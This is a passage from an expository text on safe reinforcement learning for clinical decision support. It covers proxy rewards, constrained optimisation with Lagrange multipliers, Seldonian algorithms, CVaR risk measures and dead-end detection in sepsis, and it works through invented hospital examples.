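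Later papers mostly narrow the dispute. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, having several aims does not in itself rule out a single reward, because the state can include weights that change with the situation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward cannot represent values that cannot be compared. For example, a hospital that refuses to rank dignity against survival can't express that refusal as a number. Designers can also keep several rewards separate, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can always capture a set of acceptable policies if those policies are deterministic.

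These limits matter more for training an AI agent than for choosing ε, because after a trial a hospital can measure deaths and group averages separately for each ε and apply any rule to the results. For training, Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms that already handle strict priorities, fixed limits and risk aversion.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Designers usually reward something they can record, and hope it tracks what they care about. Two medical cases show how this can go wrong.

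*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. So Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients flagged for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

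The algorithm predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, so a fairness penalty on errors in predicted cost would have corrected little. The researchers instead worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to change the target from cost to a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

The "AI Clinician" had a target much closer to what doctors want. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained it on hospital records to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died, with no intermediate rewards, so no number of small comforts could outweigh a death. But the reward ignored lasting disability and gave no direct signal about which doses were dangerous.

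In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor and colleagues (2022) later tested the system on four kinds of decision that clinical experts considered hazardous. The original AI Clinician recommended three of the four less often than human doctors did, with no significant difference for the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to reflect these hazards and retrained the system, which made its recommendations safer without lowering its estimated performance. This is encouraging evidence for including safety terms in the reward, but the estimates came from old records, which are a weak basis for judging a new treatment policy. The method also depends on experts identifying the hazards beforehand.

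### Rewarding the person's own skill

A patient's outcome doesn't show whether the doctor is becoming more or less able to manage without the system, which matters on the day the system fails. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added this to the reward. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a series of fictional people. For each question, the system offered no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. Its reward was

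$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d,$$

where p records whether the current answer is correct and d records whether the participant later answers a test question correctly without AI. (This λ is a weight, unrelated to the threshold for prediction sets.) The researchers learned policies from the answers of 142 people and then tested them on 316 and 964 others. They trained separate policies for people with high and low "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

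Rewarding accuracy alone (λ = 0) worked well. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, against 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, those with a low need for cognition reached 77%, against 73% for the AI. Both results show complementarity, but a real system would probably gain much less. The system in these experiments had access to whether the AI's recommendation was correct on each question, and the accuracy policy often withheld help when it was wrong. A real system would have to estimate whether the recommendation was correct.

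Rewarding learning alone (λ = 1) produced much weaker results. In the first experiment, it beat the accuracy policy on the later test only for people with a low need for cognition. In the larger second experiment, it made no significant difference for either group. A policy that weighted accuracy and learning equally did not differ significantly from either single-aim policy. This could mean it balanced the two aims well, or that the statistical tests were too weak to detect a loss.

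Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people less chance to learn because it had 15 assisted questions, compared with 21 in the first. In their later manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), they add that explanations without recommendations were the only kind of help they knew of with evidence that it improves learning. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always received explanations alone than when they always received recommendations too, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. A reward term for skill achieves little if no available action reliably builds skill, and the action that seems to build it here made people's immediate decisions less safe.

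When an algorithm invests in a person's learning may also matter. In the theoretical model of *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and colleagues, 2025), investing early leads the algorithm to select more informative features for the person than investing later. Heavy discounting would discourage early investment.

The exercise study has since appeared in a journal. Co-author Krzysztof Gajos claims in an account from Harvard's engineering school that engineers "can optimize for human happiness". The experiments support a narrower claim, because the reward had no term for happiness and the term for learning had little reliable effect.

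## The case for fixed safety limits

When a hospital assigns a penalty in points to each death, the number of deaths it accepts depends on how much everyone else stands to gain. In the 100-patient example, a penalty of 1.1 points per death is just enough to make the hospital choose medium sets. If ten more patients like those in block A1 arrive, narrow sets gain 80 points in that block, lose 60 in block B2 and incur 11 in penalties. The hospital then switches to narrow sets and ten patients die, even though the only change is that more people benefit from narrow sets.

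With a fixed limit, the hospital first decides the highest death rate it will accept, say 5% of patients, and then chooses the setting with the highest average among those within the limit. Narrow sets cause ten deaths per 100 patients, which exceeds the limit, and medium sets have the highest average of the rest. Including the ten extra patients would lower the death rate for narrow sets only to 9%, so the hospital would still choose medium sets.

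A limit is also easier to state than a penalty. Any penalty above 1 point would have led to medium sets too, but the hospital can't know that 1 is the critical value without knowing how every setting performs. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, illustrate this with simulated job applicants. They predicted each applicant's aptitude, on a scale of roughly −3 to 3, from the quality of a résumé. The standard method favoured one group over the other by 0.67 points on average. An employer who wants that difference to be at most 0.1 can state that limit directly, because it is in the same units as the predictions. To get the same result from a penalty, she would need a weight of about 4.9, which the researchers found by repeating the exercise on 1,000 simulated data sets. A real employer wouldn't have those data sets.

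Limits are also easier to audit, since an inspector can count deaths and compare the rate with 5%. A hospital can defend a limit in public, too. Many people believe that small benefits to many patients should never justify letting a few die, and "we stop using the system if deaths pass this rate" fits that belief better than "a death counts for 1.1 extra points".

The obvious weakness of a fixed limit is that it does not reward doing better than the limit. If both settings met the limit, one with four deaths and a mean reward of 7.41 would rank above one with no deaths and a mean reward of 7.40. A hospital that cares about those four deaths needs to penalise deaths below the limit as well as set a limit.

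### The constrained problem

Researchers usually write a limit as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to a 1999 work by Altman. Each step now produces a cost as well as a reward. The cost could be 1 if the patient dies at that step and 0 otherwise. Write J_r for the average cumulative reward of a policy π, J_c for its average cumulative cost, and d for the limit. The problem is then

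$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

Most versions discount costs in the same way as rewards, which is a poor choice for deaths. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 could allow more than 13 deaths if they all came at the hundredth decision. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a discount factor of 1, which counts every death in full. This works when the series of decisions has an end, as in a hospital stay.

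### Finding the price that enforces the limit

The standard method turns the limit back into a penalty and lets an algorithm find the right size. It attaches a price λ to each unit of cost above the limit, called the *Lagrange multiplier* (again unrelated to the prediction-set threshold), and solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \left[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) \right].$$

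*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how algorithms do this by alternating between two tasks:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy, treating reward minus λ times cost as the reward.
2. Measure the policy's cost. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never below zero.

In the invented hospital, suppose the limit is five deaths among the 100 patients, and a policy's value is its total points minus λ for each death over the limit, or plus λ for each death under it. Narrow sets earn 750 points with ten deaths, so their value is 750 − 5λ. Medium sets earn 740 with no deaths, so their value is 740 + 5λ. (Wide sets and unaided doctors are worse than medium sets at every λ.) The higher of the two values is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 745. The hospital would get the same value from the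 coin toss between narrow and medium sets, which is the best policy under this limit if the hospital is willing to randomise.

At λ = 1, allowing one more expected death would add one point to the total. The limit therefore implicitly values preventing a death at one point, and critics of limits can fairly object that the hospital set the limit without looking at that value. But the board can look at it afterwards, and a value as low as one point is a good reason to tighten the limit.

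The method finds the correct penalty, λ, more easily than the correct policy. Suppose the hospital starts at λ = 0 and, after each batch of 100 patients, raises λ by 0.15 for each death above five or lowers it by 0.15 for each death below five.

| Batch | λ | Choice | Deaths | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Narrow | 10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Narrow | 10 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | Medium | 0 | 0.75 |
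| 4 | 0.75 | Narrow | 10 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.50 | Medium | 0 | 0.75 |

The pattern then repeats forever. Deaths average close to five per batch in the long run, but every batch has either ten or none. Smaller adjustments would keep λ closer to 1, but the alternation would continue.

This also explains an apparent conflict in the literature. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method is guaranteed to converge to the best policy given unlimited data, because constrained decision processes have no "duality gap". This means that the lowest value of the penalised problem, across all values of λ, equals the best value of the original problem. In the hospital example, both are 745. But Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces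 the best constrained policy, and conclude that the standard method can fail. Finding the right value doesn't determine which policy to use, because some of the policies that tie at λ = 1 break the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adding λ to the state and continuing to adjust it while the policy is in use. For the hospital, that would mean continuing to alternate between policies as in the table, which is mathematically correct but which hospitals seem very unlikely to do.

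So a limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty when, at the right penalty, one policy is clearly best and meets the limit. Otherwise, a designer can deliberately set the penalty too high. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the state also records the cost so far, and the penalty applies to every sequence of events that breaks the limit. If the penalty is large enough, every best policy is sure to meet the limit on average cost. The result can be overcautious, though few people would regret that in the hospital example, where a penalty of 2 points per death selects medium sets and gives up the five extra points that the coin toss would earn.

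### Two medical systems with multipliers

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a multiplier to treatment policies for sepsis and for acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) over 96 hours. The limit applies to the average cost per decision, and the benchmark calculates this cost from the patient's condition at the moment of each decision. A dangerous episode that starts and ends between two decisions therefore adds nothing to the cost, and one very dangerous moment among many safe ones barely raises the average.

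*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that make clinical decisions, removes invalid actions and then uses one multiplier for safety and another for the cost of diagnostic tests. Missed escalations, meaning serious cases that the agent fails to pass on, count so heavily against the safety limit that the safety multiplier would have grown large enough to destabilise training. The developers capped it at 6. The cap is a sensible engineering fix, but once the multiplier reaches it, further violations can't increase the penalty weight. The safety limit then acts as a fixed penalty, and nothing guarantees that the agent will meet the limit.

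The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, even without a cap, an agent may break the limit while λ is still adjusting. It also covers Constrained Policy Optimization, a more complicated method that limits the estimated cost of each policy update and checks the estimate before accepting the change. This reduces violations during training, but it depends on good estimates.

### What a limit on the average still allows

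*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of a policy that meets its limit on average but causes far more damage in some runs. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage and lets it choose again, or go right, which ends the task. If average damage must not exceed 5, the best policy that ignores its own history is to go left with probability 5/6. Average damage is then exactly 5, but about 17% of runs end with no damage, 13% end with more than 10 units, and nearly 3% with 20 or more. An agent that must keep damage to 5 in *every* run has to keep count, going left five times and then right. It earns the same average reward with no variation between runs.

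An average limit, like average reward, does not account for how harm is distributed among patients. The coin toss meets the 5% ceiling, but all five expected deaths are in block B2, where half the patients die. A percentage limit is also partly vulnerable to the arithmetic that undermines a penalty. If block A1 had 200 patients instead of 70, ten deaths would be 4.3% of all patients, and narrow sets would meet the limit. The hospital could set a separate ceiling for B2 if it can identify the patients in that block.

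Researchers have developed several stricter kinds of limit. The examples below concern a patient with diabetes, for whom low blood sugar is dangerous.

| What the limit covers | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[total cost] ≤ d | Patients average at most 0.1 hours of low blood sugar |
| Probability of failure | P(any failure) ≤ δ | At most 1% of patients ever have low blood sugar |
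| Total cost in every case | P(total cost ≤ ξ) = 1 | No patient has more than 2 hours of it |
| Cost at every step | Cost ≤ limit at each decision | No single dose exceeds a set maximum |

A treatment can meet a limit on average cost but exceed a limit on the probability of failure, or the reverse. Suppose one treatment gives 1% of patients ten hours of low blood sugar each, and another gives 10% of patients one hour each. Both average 0.1 hours per patient, so both meet the first limit in the table, but only the first treatment keeps the probability of failure to 1%. If every episode lasts at least an hour, the hospital could ensure that at most 1% of patients have one by lowering the limit on the average to 0.01 hours. But this would also rule out the first treatment, which meets the 1% limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a suitable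 limit on cost can imply a limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent.

For a death, which happens at most once per patient, the average undiscounted cost *is* the probability, so the distinction disappears.

The last two kinds of limit in the table allow no chance of a violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats keeping a total within its budget with probability 1 as a separate, stricter problem than limiting the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires limits to hold even while the system is learning, and mentions healthcare and planetary exploration as fields where researchers have tried to impose a limit at every step. A maximum dose is easy to enforce this way because the system controls the dose, but nobody can guarantee that a patient's blood sugar will never fall too low. Insulin's effect on a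 person varies from day to day.

### Removing unsafe options

A system that chooses which options to offer can leave out the dangerous ones. Designers can write a filter for this by hand from expert knowledge or have a program learn one. In an action-set system, the filter would run first, and the usual scoring would then build the set from the remaining options.

If the filter removes any action whose probability of leading to a bad outcome exceeds some threshold, it has to account for later consequences, because an action can be harmless now and leave no safe option later. A fire crew may drive safely into a valley and find an hour later that every road out is burning. The filter therefore needs information about which outcomes are bad, how each action changes the situation, and what the current situation is. Thomas and colleagues note that working out which choices are safe takes detailed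 knowledge of the problem and is sometimes impossible. A system also cannot filter out a drug because of an allergy that only the doctor knows about.

The threshold also has to be strict enough for the whole series of decisions, because small risks add up. If no action passes, the system needs a fallback, such as showing the doctor every option with a warning.

A filter of this kind would not have saved anyone in the invented hospital. The ten patients in B2 died because narrow sets left out the treatment they needed. Removing any option can cause harm, so a safe action-set system also needs rules about which options must stay in. A hospital could require, for example, that the set always include the standard treatment for a diagnosis unless the patient's record rules it out.

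### Adding a limit to the action-set system

The action-set system has a single setting, ε, so adding a limit to its objective is straightforward. With C for the cost at each step and d for the ceiling, the designer chooses

$$\varepsilon^*_d = \underset{\varepsilon \in [0,1]}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_{t+1}\right] \le d .$$

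The search for ε relies on the average reward changing smoothly. Straitouri and colleagues prove this only for rewards, but their proof appears to carry over to any bounded cost. It uses induction on the number of decisions left, and its only requirement of the reward is that it is bounded. Replacing r_max with the largest possible cost, c_max, gives a bound of L_c · c_max/(1 − γ)² on how fast the average cost can change. Straitouri and colleagues do not claim this result, which is inferred from their proof.

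A similar argument gives a simpler bound for an undiscounted risk of death. Over T decisions, the probability of death changes by at most T · L_c · |ε − ε′|. Like the bound on reward, this one is too loose to be useful in practice. With ten decisions and σ = 0.01, it would allow the risk of death to change by up to 16 percentage points when ε shifts by only 0.0001. If a hospital had shown that ε = 0.30 was safe, the bound would therefore give it almost no assurance about ε = 0.29.

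The search would have to discard any interval where the measured cost is so far above the ceiling that no setting inside could meet it, and compare rewards only among settings that seem to meet the ceiling. The original rule discards intervals whose reward falls too far below the highest found so far. If that highest reward came from an unsafe setting that produces narrow sets, the search could discard the safe settings.

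There may be no value of ε that keeps deaths within the limit. At ε = 1 the doctor is unaided, so if unaided doctors already exceed the limit and no other setting meets it, the hospital must either relax the limit or stop using the system. Stopping would not meet the limit either, because the doctors would then be unaided. A limit on deaths in intensive care has to allow for patients whom nobody could have saved.

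A ceiling also doesn't stop the search from trying unsafe settings, which is a harder problem. With β = 2, the search tests ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75 on four cases each, then each remaining midpoint on 16, then 64. If ε = 0.25 produces narrow sets, those four patients each face a 10% risk of death. There is a 66% chance that all four survive, and the search would then test neighbouring settings on more patients without any warning of the danger. A hospital could instead start at ε = 1 and reduce it in small steps, stopping at the first sign of harm. This would expose fewer people to bad settings, but the hospital would still have to go past the edge of the safe range to find it.

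### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues propose that an algorithm should have to pass a safety test before anyone uses what it has learned. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, so that g is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and picks a tolerated error rate δ. If the algorithm a produces the policy a(D) from data D, it must satisfy

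$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The probability is over the data sets that the algorithm might receive, because an unlucky sample can make a bad policy look good. With δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of those data sets would lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable policy. This differs from a 5% chance of harm to each patient. The user can set the acceptable risk to patients separately, through g. For example, the user could define g so that a cancer test is unacceptable if it misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours.

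A typical Seldonian algorithm works like this:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to pick a candidate policy that should perform well and also pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate how bad the candidate's undesirable behaviour could plausibly be.
4. If even that pessimistic figure is acceptable, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

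Thomas and colleagues tested this on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. Their Seldonian algorithm learned from the results of an existing dosing policy, and could replace that policy only if the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. A standard algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar often proposed policies that made it more common, and some of these also earned less reward than the original policy. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed a policy with either fault, and it found a safe improvement with one to five months of data.

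This is good evidence for testing a policy before using it, but weaker evidence for choosing limits over penalties, because the standard algorithm chose the policy with the best estimate without allowing for error. A penalty combined with the same statistical caution might also have done well.

An algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" would satisfy the definition. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the same idea, acknowledges this and argues that the designer's objective should score such an algorithm as nearly useless. In many applications, people can keep using their existing way of making the decision when the algorithm finds no solution, though that method may itself be unsafe. The framework also covers only behaviour that the user thought to define, as Thomas and colleagues point out.

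One advantage of a Seldonian test for action sets is that a hospital could start from records it already has. But records of unaided doctors don't show what the same doctors would do with fewer options, so the hospital would still need some trial with real sets.

### The loan example

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for one-off decisions. RobinHood learns from past records and lets users write their own definitions of fairness. The paper proves that the chance of the algorithm returning an unfair policy stays below a level the user picks. Its applications include loan approval and a tutoring system that was tested in a user study.

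For example, suppose a bank requires 95% confidence that the approval rate for men exceeds the rate for women by no more than 10 percentage points. Suppose also that, on the data held back for the test, a candidate rule approves 64% of men and 60% of women. The measured gap is 4 points, but the true gap could be larger.

| Applicants of each sex in the test | Plausible upper limit on the gap | Result |
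|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 points | No Solution Found |
| 500 | 9 points | Rule approved |

These upper limits assume that the averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. A strict version uses a bound that holds for any distribution, such as Hoeffding's inequality. With 500 applicants of each sex, that bound puts the upper limit at about 16 points, so the same rule would fail. It would need roughly 2,050 applicants of each sex to pass, about four times as many.

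Approval rates are also easier to check than most outcomes, because the bank can apply the new rule to every past applicant and count the approvals. If the limit were on unpaid debts instead, the bank would have no repayment records for the applicants it turned away.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one reviewer objected to the claim that RobinHood returns "fair" solutions. The reviewer argued that the algorithm guarantees that a model has certain statistical properties, and that fairness measures are just one use of the algorithm. The criticism applies equally to safety. A bank that passes the test above has shown that its approval rates are close, but it could still be charging women higher interest.

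## The case for judging a system by its worst outcomes

A limit on deaths controls how often one specified harm occurs, but many harms vary in severity. Suppose two treatments each cause a stroke in 5% of patients, but the strokes are mild with one treatment and disabling with the other. Both treatments meet a 5% limit on strokes. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to measure how severe the strokes are.

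Judging a system by its worst outcomes matters most when a loss can't be made up for later, as when a stroke leaves a patient unable to speak. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), which trains AI agents in invented clinics, notes that an improving average can hide worse results on rare, high-stakes cases.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance describe the worst fraction α of outcomes, such as the worst tenth.

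*Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest score z such that at least a fraction α of cases score z or less. It doesn't measure how far below z those cases fall. In the 100-patient example, the VaR of narrow sets for the worst 15% of patients is 5. It would still be 5 if the ten patients who die had lived and scored 4.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average score within the worst fraction of outcomes. Under narrow sets, CVaR for the worst 15% is 1.7, and it would rise to 4.3 if those ten patients had scored 4. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) calls CVaR a gold standard in banking regulation.

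Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula for CVaR in 2000 that avoids having to find the worst cases first. For scores Z, where higher is better, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{b}\left\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-Z)^+\big] \right\}.$$

Here b is a target score, and (b − Z)⁺ is how far a case falls short of it, or zero if it doesn't. For medium sets and the worst tenth, nobody falls short of a target of 4 or 5, so the formula gives 4 and 5. At a target of 6, ten patients fall short by one point, so the average shortfall is 0.1 and the formula gives 6 − 10 × 0.1 = 5. At 7 it gives 4. The maximum is 5, which is the average score of the ten worst-off patients.

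The other settings do worse on this measure, and two related measures lead to the same choice.

| Measure | Unaided | Narrow sets | Medium sets | Wide sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst tenth | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Worst single patient | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 1 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

Medium sets have the highest CVaR for every α below 0.9, so the hospital doesn't need to choose α precisely. If it looks at the worst tenth of outcomes, any score for death below 5 leads to medium sets, so it doesn't need to score death precisely either.

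A *worst-case* or robust objective scores a system only by its worst possible outcome. It is useless if one patient will die under every setting, because every setting then scores 0. The CVaR of the worst tenth would still separate medium sets (4.5) from an unaided doctor (3.6). Robust objectives can also guard against a wrong model of the world. CVaR does this to a limited extent, because the CVaR of the worst tenth is the lowest average the hospital could see if its mix of patients changed, as long as no kind of patient became more than ten times as common.

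*Exponential utility* counts every case but gives bad ones much more weight. The version in the table is −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θZ)], where θ sets the degree of caution. At θ = 1, each point lost multiplies a patient's weight by about 2.7. Medium sets score higher than narrow sets once θ exceeds roughly 0.03. The measure has convenient mathematical properties, but a hospital board would find it much easier to discuss "the worst tenth of patients" than a value of θ.

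### The worst-off patients and one patient's worst futures

The worst outcomes can fall on patients who were always going to do badly, or result from bad luck that could have struck anyone. Suppose ten identifiable patients out of 100 are certain to die under one policy, while every patient has a 10% risk of death under another. Survivors score 8 under both policies.

| Measure | Ten certain deaths | 10% risk for everyone |
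|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Worst tenth of all results | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score of the worst-off ten patients | 0 | 7.2 |
| Patients who die in the worst tenth of their own possible futures | 10 | 100 |

CVaR usually refers to the measure in the second row, which pools all the results and so can't distinguish the two policies. A hospital that wants to protect its worst-off patients has to average each patient's possible outcomes first, then look at the patients with the lowest averages. If those patients share an age or ethnicity, this becomes a question of fairness between groups. A doctor who wants to protect an individual patient needs to look at the worst of that patient's possible outcomes.

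### Why the best plan today may look wrong tomorrow

Using CVaR for a series of decisions can mean choosing a plan and later abandoning it. Suppose a patient is about to have a test, with equal chances of a good and a bad result. After a good result, she scores 10. After a bad one, her doctor can either operate, with equal chances of a score of 9 and death (a score of 0), or give a drug that guarantees a score of 4. The doctor judges each plan by the worst half of its outcomes.

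Before the test, the worst half consists of every future with a bad result. Surgery averages 4.5 in those futures and the drug averages 4, so the plan with the best CVaR is to operate. After a bad result, the worst half of the remaining futures averages 0 with surgery and 4 with the drug, so the doctor now prefers the drug.

*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this *time inconsistency* as a well-known problem with static risk measures, which apply once to the total. The example also shows that static CVaR can be less cautious than it sounds. Once the patient is in the bad half, the original plan maximises only her average and accepts an even chance of death for an extra half point. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) cites an investment problem in which a cautious investor likewise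 becomes indifferent to risk partway through.

One of several proposed repairs is to keep to the original plan by remembering the target b from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. As *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) recounts, Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a policy needs only the current state and a running record of past costs, not the full history. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) treats the record as a budget that starts at b and falls with each reward. The task is then to minimise the average shortfall at the end, which is an ordinary average. With a target of 9 in the example, surgery falls short by 4.5 on average and the drug by 5, so the doctor operates as planned.

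This makes the plan consistent, but it may be hard to defend at the bedside. If a second patient in the same condition had collected 5 points earlier in her stay, her remaining target would be 4. The drug would always meet it, so she would get the drug while the first patient got surgery. The shortfall also appears only at the end of the series, so a learning program gets little guidance along the way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) says that this often forces designers to use makeshift fixes such as capping rewards, and proposes reformulating the problem instead. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) builds on the target method by combining it with protection against corrupted data.

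Another fix is to apply CVaR again at every step, working backwards from the end. In the example, the doctor would plan to give the drug and would still want to give it after the test. According to *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, a risk measure is time-consistent only if it can be built from one-step measures in this way. The drawback is that caution compounds from step to step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that, at α = 0.5, this approach assumes the worst half of what could happen at every step. For ten coin tosses worth one point per head, the average total is 5 and the worst half of totals averages about 3.8, but the step-by-step measure treats every toss as tails and gives 0.

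A third proposal changes α as events unfold. After the bad test, the doctor would use α = 1, because every remaining future was already in the worst half. Some researchers hoped to train one policy that would work for every α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* examines why such methods have failed and concludes that the approach itself is flawed. Exponential utility avoids the reversal, at least without discounting, because past rewards change the weight of every possible future by the same factor.

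Time inconsistency, like the limits of a single reward, matters mainly when designers train the AI agent, because the agent has to rank actions at every step. A hospital choosing ε only needs to compare the CVaR of patients' totals at each setting. The argument that the risk of death changes smoothly with ε also seems to extend to CVaR over a fixed number of decisions, though the bound would be ten times looser for the worst tenth.

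### Detecting medical dead ends

A filter for unsafe actions has to account for what could happen after each action. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to learn such a filter from hospital records. It defines a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

The method trains two networks. One estimates the risk of death after each treatment and the other estimates the chance of recovery, both assuming the best possible care from then on. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, then under the theory a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A hospital would presumably avoid that treatment altogether if a safer one existed. In a true dead end the rule would forbid every treatment, so it is useful only as an early warning.

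The researchers used records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses. A treatment gets a red flag if the networks estimate at least a 25% risk of death and at most a 75% chance of recovery, and a patient's state gets one if the median treatment crosses those thresholds. These thresholds are much looser than the definition of a dead end, which requires certain death, but the team chose them to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

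Among patients whose records were not used to train the networks, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Applied to all 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors in the test group, the dead-end rates would amount to about eight correct flags and five false ones, because even a low false-positive rate adds up across so many survivors. Persistent flags are more informative, since 32.6% of the patients who died stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

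Fatemi and colleagues also aligned the records of 151 patients at the time of each patient's first flag. Those who lived and those who died looked similar before the flag and diverged after it, and the networks rated other available treatments as safer than the ones the doctors gave. The researchers take this as a sign that treatment may help create dead ends. That is possible, but doctors give stronger drugs to patients they can see getting worse, and the records may not contain everything the doctors saw. The records also count some patients as dead from the moment doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment, so nobody can tell from those records whether these patients could have lived.

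*medR* (2026) also objects that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. In its experiments, a policy that learned only from survival and death performed worse than one rewarded for stabilising the patient. But a reward for stable measurements can miss what matters to the patient.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) added CVaR to the method. The new version estimates a distribution of possible futures after each treatment and raises a flag based on the worst fraction of them. It therefore guards each patient against her own bad futures rather than giving priority to the worst-off patients in the hospital. On records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, it gave warnings ten hours earlier on average than the original method. It also more accurately separated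 patients who died from those who lived, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.663 |
| With a penalty on overoptimistic estimates | 0.769 |
| With the distribution of futures | 0.774 |
| With both | 0.791 |

CVaR probably contributed little to the better separation. The penalty alone, which doesn't involve CVaR, produced more than 80% of the full improvement. CVaR is also just a rescaled probability of death, because each future ends in either death or survival. If the true risk is 5%, then half of the worst tenth of futures end in death. With exact estimates, the hospital could therefore get the same earlier warnings by lowering the original method's threshold. The gain more likely comes from how the networks learn.

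Earlier warnings also came for patients who survived, so false alarms are a real drawback. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments, and both teams warn that nobody should use their flags alone to deny a patient care. Fatemi and colleagues intend the method to narrow the doctor's options and draw attention to danger, which would suit an action-set system well. But they did not test it with doctors or on data from a separate hospital.

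### Prediction sets for cautious decision-makers

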